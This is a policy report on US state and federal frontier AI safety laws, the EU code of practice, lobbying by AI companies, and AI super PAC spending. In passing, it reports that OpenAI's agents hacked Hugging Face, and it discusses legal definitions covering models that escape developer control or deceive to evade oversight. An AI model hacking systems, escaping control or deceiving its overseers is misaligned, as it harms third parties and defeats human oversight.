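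Newsom's stated objection to SB 1047 also applies to SB 53, which is at least as focused on the largest companies. SB 53 keeps the same computing threshold and applies its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. He more likely signed it because it dropped the duties the companies disliked.

The veto had shown that a bill the companies opposed would probably fail, so legislators had to offer one they could accept. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before the final votes, but OpenAI did not. In August 2025, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final law includes a narrow version of this idea, which lets the state accept a federal incident-reporting system in place of its own.

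Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, says that OpenAI worked consistently to weaken both California bills. Encode was one of three sponsors of SB 53, according to the California Legislature (2025), and OpenAI subpoenaed Calvin over his work on it. After Newsom signed the law, OpenAI welcomed it as a step toward agreement with federal rules. By May 2026, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, was counting the law as a success for the company's strategy, according to Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* (2026). He credited governors' offices, which he said worried about losing AI business. Newsom's spokesperson denied that any one company had engineered the governor's decisions.

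### Three laws on one template

California's law took effect on January 1, 2026. The New York and Illinois laws copy most of its definitions. They all concern a "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve one of three things:

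- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack or a serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight;
- a model that escapes the control of its developer or user.

A developer above the revenue threshold must publish a safety plan, which the laws call a frontier AI framework, and follow it. The plan must explain, among other things, how the company decides whether a model is dangerous, what it does about the danger, how it protects the model from theft and how it manages risks from models it uses only internally. When the company releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. It may black out trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but must explain why.

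| Subject | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but safety plans and audits start in January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes, with a published report |
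| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Who can sue | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes, with monthly updates to the employee |

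New York's legislature passed a stronger Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. According to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, that version would have barred a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing 100 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. It also allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would rewrite it. The amendment replaced the original text with one close to California's. According to Politico, Calvin thinks OpenAI brought about this change largely by pressing Hochul.

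The amended text of New York's law, published by the New York State Senate, does not require audits. It requires a company's plan to describe how the company uses third parties to assess risks, and its reports on new models to state to what extent outside evaluators took part. A company could truthfully answer that it used none. Some accounts say that New York requires audits, probably because the bill's first version did.

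Illinois does require audits, under SB 315, which its House passed unanimously in May 2026 and Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6. The law sets detailed requirements for auditors' competence and conflicts of interest, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic backed it. OpenAI had earlier supported SB 3444, the Illinois bill that would have shielded developers from liability for catastrophes. The American Innovators Network, a lobbying group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, opposed SB 315, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*.

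### Matching laws or ever stricter ones

OpenAI calls its plan "reverse federalism". Congress has not passed a national standard, so the company wants enough large states to pass nearly identical laws that together would serve as one. Lehane told Politico that he modeled the plan on the technology industry's work on data privacy, where lobbyists got many states to pass nearly identical laws. Privacy advocates saw those laws as giveaways, mainly because people could not sue over violations. None of the three frontier laws lets private citizens sue either.

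In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) says every state should require published safety plans and risk assessments, incident reports and independent audits. He argues that further requirements would divert money from safety. He also argues that the federal government should evaluate national security risks because states lack the classified information and technical staff to do so.

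Anthropic wants each state to go further than the last. Cesar Fernandez, its head of state and local government relations, told WIRED (2026) that disclosure and "self reporting" are no longer enough to keep the most powerful systems safe. Anthropic also thinks governments should be able to block a dangerous model, but it would reserve that power for federal officials.

The two plans conflicted in Massachusetts in July 2026, when the state Senate added AI rules to an economic development bill. Developers would have to let independent evaluators test their models for catastrophic risks at least every 120 days, and the findings would be public. Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, reports that Anthropic called the proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". OpenAI and Google oppose it.

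An Illinois auditor will check whether a company followed its own plan, while a Massachusetts evaluator would judge whether the model itself is dangerous. OpenAI's head of state policy, Donnie Fowler, compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluation to taking the engine apart and rebuilding it every few months. He said that inconsistency between states "doesn't mean safer. It just means confusion." OpenAI also warns that the reviews would delay models that help defend against cyberattacks.

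The comparison with a car inspection works partly against OpenAI, because a state sets the standard for brake lights, while an AI developer writes the standard that its Illinois auditor will apply. The warning about delay is also less persuasive than it sounds, since Massachusetts could not use the findings to halt development. Most of the delay would come from the time evaluators need with the model and from the company's response to a bad result. A more serious problem is that few organizations have the expertise to test whether a model would help with biological weapons. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) notes that lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls of mandatory audits.

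The Massachusetts House passed its own version of the bill 148–2 without any AI rules, and negotiators from the two chambers have been trying to reconcile the versions since July 30. Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, explains that the bill dies if they do not finish by January 5, 2027. OpenAI gets what it wants if the bill dies, so it has little reason to compromise. California may reopen the question anyway. The Assure Act, a California bill reported in December 2026, would put outside safety auditors in major AI companies and cover more developers, according to Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*.

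| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Asked for changes, then leaned in favor | Opposed | Google and Meta opposed it, while Musk leaned in favor |
| SB 53 | Endorsed | Sought to weaken it, then welcomed it | Trade groups whose members include Google and Meta opposed it |
| RAISE Act | Criticized the 2025 version, then supported the law | Pressed for California's terms, then supported the law | A super PAC network (campaign groups that may spend unlimited sums), funded partly by OpenAI's president, campaigned against its sponsor |
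| SB 315 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Andreessen Horowitz's group opposed it |
| Massachusetts bill | Supports | Opposes | Google opposes |

OpenAI's plan offers much of the uniformity that companies seek from federal preemption, but any state can still pass a stricter law, and a law that OpenAI helped to pass can make that easier. Under the Illinois statute, for example, a federal standard can replace the statute's own rules only if it requires audits at least as rigorous. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, which also sponsored SB 53, told Transformer that safety advocates have more bargaining power when stronger laws are already in place.

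### Do strict laws shut out smaller companies?

Critics say Anthropic wants rules that it can afford and its smaller rivals cannot. Philip Morris's competitors made a similar complaint about the 2009 tobacco law. Fernandez told WIRED that it was hard to imagine a startup reaching the $500 million revenue threshold. The magazine replied that Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and Mistral have each raised billions of dollars and could reach it soon.

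If yearly audits and the staff to support them cost $5 million, an invented figure, a company just over the revenue threshold would spend 1% of its revenue on them. Anthropic, whose revenue was running at $47 billion a year in May 2026, would spend about 0.01%. Even so, 1% is unlikely to drive out a company that can afford to train a frontier model. Massachusetts would require at least three evaluations a year, so complying there would cost more. A shortage of qualified evaluators could hurt newcomers more than the fees, if established companies booked the evaluators first.

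The current laws favor companies below the threshold, perhaps too much. A startup with billions of dollars from investors but hardly any sales could train a very powerful model without having to publish a safety plan. It would still have to report critical incidents and publish basic facts about the models it releases, but New York's penalties for failing to do so apply only to developers above the threshold.

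The companies that object most to the Massachusetts bill are about as large as Anthropic. If the bill gives Anthropic an advantage, it probably comes at the expense of OpenAI and Google. Anthropic may well profit if buyers and regulators value the kind of testing it already does, but that motive would not make the testing less useful.

### Do the laws only write down what companies already do?

The laws themselves are part of the evidence for this charge. GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces the statute, in which California's legislature found that the major developers had already made it an industry practice to publish safety frameworks. Anthropic's endorsement likewise described the bill as formalizing what leading developers did. CSIS concludes that stricter proposals have failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice have become law. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Wants to Rewrite Its Washington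 Playbook With ‘Reverse Federalism’ Strategy* says more bluntly that the companies are "now dictating their own rules".

However, not every company was already doing the work. The Future of Life Institute, a safety advocacy group, graded seven developers in 2025 and found that only three reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks, such as help with bioterrorism. Requiring all seven to publish test results is therefore a bigger change for the other four. Most developers also had new duties to report risks from internal models to the state and to give whistleblowers legal protection. Anthropic's main argument is that without a law, competition would tempt developers to cut back.

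SB 53 can slow that kind of retreat but cannot prevent it. A developer may weaken its plan at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its main safety policy and withdrew a pledge not to train more capable models unless it had adequate safeguards. It explained the change publicly, which is all California's law requires of a company that revises its plan.

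The duty to follow one's own plan also rewards modest or vague promises. A company that commits to ten tests and runs nine breaks the law, even though it has run more tests than a company that commits to five and runs them all. In the first public dispute over compliance, that same month, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its plan required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards only for models that could also act on their own for long periods.

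Incident reports should provide better evidence, but outsiders cannot see them. California exempts them from its public records law and will publish only anonymized totals, starting in 2027. New York's first summary is due in 2028. Nobody outside the state government can yet tell how many reports California has received, or whether they led to anything.

SB 53 also defines a critical incident narrowly. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk, which requires mass casualties or more than $1 billion of damage. Deception by a model counts if the model uses it to get around its developer's controls and so materially raises catastrophic risk. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. This was one of the year's best-known AI accidents, but OpenAI probably did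 not have to report it unless the agents' behavior met the deception test.

The penalties alone would not deter a large company. At its May revenue rate, Anthropic takes in $3 million in about half an hour. A company may worry more about the threat of a public lawsuit over a broken safety promise than about the fine.

The evidence so far mostly supports the second charge against the California and New York laws, but less so against the Illinois law. That law imposes the first compulsory yearly audits on developers, and the audit reports will let outsiders check at least whether a company kept its commitments, but the audits do not start until 2028.

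### Europe's code of practice

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on all developers of general-purpose models and stricter duties on developers of the most powerful ones. Because the Act's wording is broad, independent experts wrote a code of practice that explains how to comply. The code was published in July 2025 after long consultation with companies and others. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that refuses must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

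OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, leaving out those on transparency and copyright. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. The first list of signatories included no major Chinese developer.

The European rules are broader than the American ones. Their strictest duties start at 10²⁵ training operations, a tenth of the American threshold. In May 2026, CSIS counted three models above the American threshold and about fifteen between the two. Those counts rely on outside estimates, which miss many models because developers seldom disclose how much computation they used. The European rules also require developers to assess a wider set of dangers, including large-scale manipulation. The code requires evaluation by outsiders unless a model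 is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find qualified experts.

Its deadlines for reporting depend on what happened:

- two days if an incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure;
- five days if it involves a major breach of cybersecurity;
- ten days if someone dies;
- fifteen days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

A hack like the one on Hugging Face seems to fall under the five-day deadline, although a company could argue that the Act does not cover a model it is still testing and has not put on the European market.

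Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, restrict or withdraw a model from the market, and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine for a company with $47 billion in revenue is about $1.4 billion, compared with $3 million in New York. The code is the nearest thing in AI to a negotiated rule that a regulator can enforce, and the companies negotiated over it knowing that the Act would bind them anyway.

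### Why a law can do what a private pact cannot

Companies could also agree among themselves to slow down, without waiting for legislation. But a lawsuit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google of illegally making such an agreement at the expense of paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (September 2026).

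The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to agree on unreasonable restraints of trade, and a pact to hold back better products could easily be one. The plaintiffs will need evidence of an actual agreement, because companies may lawfully reach the same cautious decision separately. If they have that evidence, good intentions may not help the defendants. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court replied that the argument belonged before Congress, because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good for the public.

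A statute can avoid the antitrust problem. If a law orders every developer to pause when a model fails a test, each company is obeying the law, so there is no agreement to challenge. Congress can also exempt cooperation from antitrust law. A state can shield private cooperation too, but the Supreme Court requires the state to state its policy clearly and actively supervise the companies. Under a doctrine that dates from 1961, competitors may lobby together for a law, even one that would limit competition.

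None of the three state laws requires developers to slow down, so they would not protect a pact to do so. According to Transformer, Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, asked federal antitrust officials for a narrower protection, a safe harbor that would let OpenAI and Anthropic work together on safety evaluations. The four car makers' 2019 deal with California drew an antitrust investigation, and even an investigation that ends without charges can discourage cooperation. A law also covers companies that would never join a pact, so careful developers would not lose customers to less careful ones, as Smith & Wesson did.

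| Measure | What the companies gave | What they got | Did it last? | Did it make anything safer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, 2024 | Lobbying | A veto | It never became law | No |
| SB 53, 2025 | Published safety plans, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers | No audits, no duty of care and small penalties | In force since January 2026, but it has not yet faced a new governor | Somewhat, by making safety promises enforceable |
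| RAISE Act, 2025 to 2026 | Faster incident reports, and fees to pay for the new office | An end to the ban on unreasonably risky releases, and lower penalties | It starts in January 2027 | Not yet |
| SB 315, 2026 | Yearly audits | Rules close to those in California and New York | It starts in January 2027, with audits in 2028 | Not yet, but outsiders will be able to check more |
| Massachusetts bill, 2026 | Nothing so far | Nothing so far | It dies if legislators do not agree by January 5, 2027 | No, though its tests would be the most demanding of any state's |
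| EU code of practice, 2025 | Risk assessments, outside evaluation and incident reports | A clear way to show that they comply with the AI Act | In effect, with fines possible since August 2026 | Somewhat, through duties that a regulator can inspect |

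## The campaign for a federal law that overrides state AI laws

While negotiating with state legislatures, many AI companies were also asking Congress to override state AI laws. Republican leaders tried twice in 2025 to attach such a measure to larger bills and failed both times. The Trump administration then turned to executive orders and lawsuits. By the end of 2026, members of Congress were either offering preemption only in exchange for federal safety duties or not offering it at all.

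### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 Republicans on a House committee added a clause to President Trump's tax and spending bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years. It exempted laws that treat AI like any other technology, but it set no federal rules to replace the ones it blocked. The House passed the bill on May 22 by 215 votes to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for it, said later that she had not known about the clause and would have voted no, which would have defeated the bill.

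Republicans used a budget bill because the Senate can pass one with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. Senate rules limit such bills to taxes and spending, so Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote the ban as a condition on federal money. States that regulated AI would have lost their share of a new $500 million fund.

Lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft reportedly pushed for the moratorium. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposed it in the New York Times and asked instead for a federal law requiring developers to publish their safety practices. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors also objected.

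Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects musicians against AI copies of their voices, decided the outcome. On June 29 she and Cruz agreed on a five-year version of the clause that would have spared laws on child safety and people's likenesses, but only if those laws did not unduly burden AI. She withdrew her support the next day. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the clause. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it. Cruz voted against his own proposal after the deal collapsed, so not all 99 senators opposed preemption in principle.

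### The defense bill and the December order

In November 2025 Trump called for a single federal standard, and House leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defense bill but gave up in early December without a vote. Some Republicans had wanted a compromise that would let states protect children and prevent fraud, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*.

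On December 11 Trump signed an executive order that gave several agencies instructions:

- The attorney general was to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the department created it in January 2026.
- The Commerce Department was to list the state laws it considered onerous and withhold some broadband grants from the states that had them.
- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a disclosure standard for AI models that would override state requirements.
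- The Federal Trade Commission was to explain when a state law that makes a company change an AI system's truthful answers conflicts with the federal ban on deceptive business practices.

Trump also told his advisers to draft recommendations for a statute, and the White House published them in March 2026. According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children, their zoning powers over data centers, and control over how their own agencies use AI. They could not regulate the development of models, which the White House called "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security.

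### Why an executive order cannot do the job

Under the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties override state law. An executive order does so only if it carries out a power that the Constitution or Congress has given the president. The Supreme Court applied this principle in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), holding that President George W. Bush could not require Texas courts to comply with an international court's ruling on Mexican prisoners. Congress has passed no statute that gives the president power over state AI laws, so the Task Force has to persuade judges that existing federal law already forbids those laws.

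One legal argument against state AI laws is that they interfere with interstate commerce. The Constitution lets Congress regulate trade between states, and courts have long inferred from this that states may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden that trade excessively, even where Congress has not acted. The argument seems to fit AI well because a developer trains one model for the whole country, so a California rule about training affects users in Texas.

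The main obstacle to challenging state AI laws over their effects in other states is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in cramped crates, though farmers in other states raised almost all of the pigs. No justice accepted the argument that a state law is void simply because it changes how companies operate elsewhere. Four would have let the farmers try to prove that the law's costs far outweighed its benefits, so a challenge based on a law's costs might still succeed. Such a challenge would be hard to win against a law that requires a company to publish a safety plan, because publishing one costs a large developer very little.

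The other theory relies on agencies, which can override state law only within the powers Congress has given them. The Federal Communications Commission regulates telephone, broadcast and similar services, and a chatbot is not obviously any of these. In 2019 a federal appeals court held that the commission, after disclaiming its own authority to regulate internet providers, could not bar states from regulating them. A policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission would explain how the agency interprets its own statute but would not bind courts or states.

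The broadband grants give the administration more practical power, because a state may drop a bill to protect its funding. About $20 billion of the $42 billion program was available for purposes other than building networks. But Congress sets the conditions on federal grants, and a federal appeals court ruled in 2018 that Trump could not withhold money from cities over their immigration policies without Congress's approval.

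The Justice Department first joined a suit against a state AI law in xAI's challenge to Colorado's rules on discrimination. It argued that the law violated equal protection, and Colorado rewrote the law before any judge ruled. The order's main effect may therefore come from the cost and uncertainty that a federal lawsuit creates for legislators. Companies also have a reason to want a statute because the next president can revoke the order.

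### The June draft: three years of preemption for three years of duties

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. States could still regulate how people use AI, and injured people could still sue under general state law.

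The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions, Great American AI Act (discussion draft)* (2026) sorts the affected state laws into two groups. The first is the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, which the draft would "federalize" by enacting similar duties nationally. The second is California's law on training-data summaries, AB 2013, and part of a California law on watermarking, which the draft would override without requiring anything comparable. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out that the draft itself does not distinguish between the two groups. The affected state provisions would stop applying in both cases.

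In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish a safety plan and follow it. They would have to report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone was in imminent danger, and hire an auditor licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. The center's authorized budget would rise from $15 million to $100 million a year. Federal and state attorneys general could both enforce these duties, so states could act even if a hostile or indifferent federal administration did not.

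The draft would be stricter than the state laws in two respects. An Illinois auditor checks only whether a company followed its own plan, but the federal auditor would also judge whether the plan was adequate, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office. Fines under the draft could reach $1 million a day, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation in California.

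The audits have two weaknesses. The developer would choose and pay the auditor, and the draft would protect auditors from claims over losses caused by models they had audited, though an auditor that approved a dangerous model could lose its license.

The sections on transparency and audits would expire after three years, like the preemption, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). If Congress then failed to act, the state laws would presumably apply again. Trahan's office presented the deadline as a way to keep Congress engaged. Both sides would have a reason to return to Congress, since companies would stand to lose their single standard and safety groups would stand to lose the federal audits.

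The draft pleased few people. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected it within hours. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), told Roll Call that preemption would be a "generational mistake" because it would turn the current floor into a ceiling. ARI had already bought advertisements in Massachusetts to pressure Trahan. LawAI, a legal research institute, called the draft the best federal attempt to date but argued that Congress should not pass it without narrower preemption and stronger federal powers. The White House, by contrast, was skeptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Two days before the draft appeared, Trump signed an order making federal reviews of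 new models voluntary.

### The FRONTIER Act: narrower preemption and a power to stop a model

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) shows how far they moved toward LawAI's position.

The bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers, but only in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. The summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the bill's targets. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether those laws would survive, but the bill would almost certainly block the evaluations that the Massachusetts Senate has proposed. It would apparently leave AB 2013 alone, because summaries of training data are not about catastrophic risk. The summary lists no expiry date for the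 preemption or the duties.

The new thresholds would close part of a gap in the state laws, which exempt startups that have raised billions of dollars from investors but have little revenue. A company with more than $50 million in revenue that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years would have to publish a safety plan and undergo yearly audits. Only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would face continuous assessment by a licensed outsider. A company with no revenue would still be exempt from both sets of requirements.

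The outside assessor would judge whether a company's precautions were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. If, to use invented numbers, a developer expects a model to produce $100 billion of benefits and puts the chance of a $5 trillion disaster at 1%, the expected loss is $50 billion and the model passes. Few people outside the company would accept those odds. Uncertainty worked against the regulator in the EPA's 1991 asbestos case, and here it would favor whoever made the more optimistic forecast, often the developer.

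Regardless of that calculation, the bill would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model after finding that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and the secretary would need a fresh finding to renew it. The company could demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order. It could then go to federal court in Washington. An assessor who found an imminent danger would have to alert the secretary within 72 hours.

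Disobeying an order could cost a company $10 million a day, about 8% of Anthropic's daily revenue at its May 2026 rate, and a willful violation would be a crime. No state frontier AI law lets officials issue such orders. The bill would also protect companies from ad hoc orders by barring any other federal official from restricting a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk.

Within days of the bill's introduction, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, then pushed for the bill to include rules on containing models. He wanted a committee vote in September. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

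### The Senate talks and the November outline

Senators Cruz, John Thune, the majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, have been working on a separate bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report on its terms. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The senators had not published any text by mid-September.

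A duty of care would go further than any state frontier law, since California dropped the one in SB 1047 to get a bill the governor would sign. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. If companies ran the tests themselves, the government would have to rely mostly on a developer's evidence when deciding whether to block its model.

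On September 16, safety and consumer groups including ARI (2026), Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked the Senate for binding government safety standards and testing of the models by independent evaluators, and asked that states keep the right to go further.

Three House members met the last demand on November 19, when Democrats Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. The bill would require safety plans, incident reports and outside checks, with civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling". Maloy's support shows that some Republicans also want to protect their states' right to legislate.

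A federal law that sets minimum standards would help companies less than one that also bars stricter state laws, but it would still help. The Illinois and California laws already let some federal rules replace their own. Other states could do the same, and a good federal law would weaken the case for new state laws.

| Proposal | State laws it would override | What would replace them | Who would enforce it | When it would expire |
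|---|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Nearly all laws specific to AI | Nothing | Nobody | After ten years |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | Laws on developing models | Safety plans, incident reports and licensed auditors | Federal and state attorneys general | After three years, along with the main duties |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Laws on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | Similar duties, plus emergency orders | The Commerce Department, and federal and state attorneys general | No date in the sponsors' summary |
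| Senate draft, September 2026 | State AI laws, with the extent unclear | A duty of care and a power to block models | The federal government, subject to court review | Not reported |
| SAFE AI Act outline, November 2026 | None that are stricter | Safety plans, incident reports, outside checks and emergency powers | The federal government, with states free to add rules | Not reported |

### Who supports what

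OpenAI has asked for a national standard since 2025 and published its own blueprint for one in 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology, a California think tank, reviewed the blueprint in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) and found that its most important requirements, including audits and evaluations of severe risks, rely on methods that do not yet exist. The criticism also applies to the House bills. A law that requires audits before anyone has agreed on how to do them could block state rules at once while the federal replacement took years to work, as happened with the EPA's evaluations under the Lautenberg Act.

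Andreessen Horowitz wants a light federal standard and has opposed most state laws on AI development. Anthropic also wants federal rules, but it opposed the moratorium and has backed state laws in the meantime. This disagreement led to heavy spending in the 2026 elections.

### Campaign money

Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were the main early donors to Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that began in August 2025. It said it had raised $125 million by the end of that year. Its founders copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, and the two share a strategist and a major donor, Andreessen Horowitz. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the network's aim as blocking state AI rules and punishing lawmakers who push them. Meta separately committed about $65 million to super PACs for state elections.

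The main rival network is Public First, which Carson founded with Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah. It supports candidates who favor AI safety rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to an affiliated group in February 2026.

The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, according to The Intercept's analysis of campaign finance records, as summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). They spent 42% of that, $21.3 million, for or against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, in a Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Bores lost in June, but said the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI."

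Leading the Future then held back in the general election, spending $7.4 million by October 26 although it had $34 million on hand. Only 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general election races by then. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) attributes the change of tactics to a backlash in both parties. The network also sent more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, which a watchdog group says broke disclosure rules.

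Most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost in November, including the groups' biggest general election bet, a candidate in South Carolina (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First, an interested party, called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but Republicans lost heavily across the country, so many of those candidates would probably have lost anyway. The Bores race is a better test of what the money can do, and the industry got the result it wanted there. It is less clear whether the campaign against Bores frightened other legislators, because Illinois passed its audit law while that campaign was under way.

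### What the cryptocurrency industry gained

Cryptocurrency companies fought the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in court while spending to elect a friendlier Congress. Grayscale, a fund manager, sued over the agency's refusal to allow a bitcoin fund on stock exchanges and won in 2023, and the SEC approved such funds in January 2024. Fairshake, the industry's super PAC, spent more than $130 million on the 2024 elections, including about $40 million to defeat Sherrod Brown, the Ohio Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee. The exchange Coinbase fought an SEC suit that threatened its business until the agency dropped the case in February 2025, under Trump. That July Trump signed the GENIUS Act, which the Senate had passed 68–30 and the House 308–122. It gave legal status to stablecoins, tokens meant to be worth a dollar, and required their issuers to hold safe assets worth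 at least as much as the coins and publish their reserves every month. The lawsuits won the industry a new product and time, and the statute gave it rules that a later SEC could not reverse on its own. Trump's victory probably helped the industry as much as either, since he chose the officials who dropped the cases.

The AI industry has copied the cryptocurrency industry's political spending but faces different politics. Few voters in 2024 had a strong opinion about cryptocurrency, so Fairshake could run advertisements on other subjects and win influence without provoking much opposition. Voters have opinions about AI because of job losses, electricity bills and their children's use of chatbots. Cryptocurrency companies also accepted a federal rule that outsiders can check, while the AI industry's first request to Congress included no such rule.

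### Fifty sets of rules, or stricter ones every year

Supporters of preemption say that companies cannot comply with fifty sets of rules. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, presents a uniform standard as the way to prevent a patchwork of state laws. State legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025 but enacted only about 100 measures, many on narrow subjects such as fake political advertisements.

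Only three states have passed frontier safety laws, and the laws are so similar that a company can meet all three incident-reporting deadlines in ordinary cases by reporting every incident within 72 hours.

The burden would grow if states demanded separate audits. If each audit cost $5 million, a figure chosen only for illustration, fifty audits would cost $250 million a year. That is about 0.5% of Anthropic's revenue, but half the revenue of a company just above the $500 million threshold. The patchwork argument is therefore stronger as a warning about the future than as a description of the present, and it is most persuasive when applied to smaller developers. States could avoid most of the cost by accepting one another's audits.

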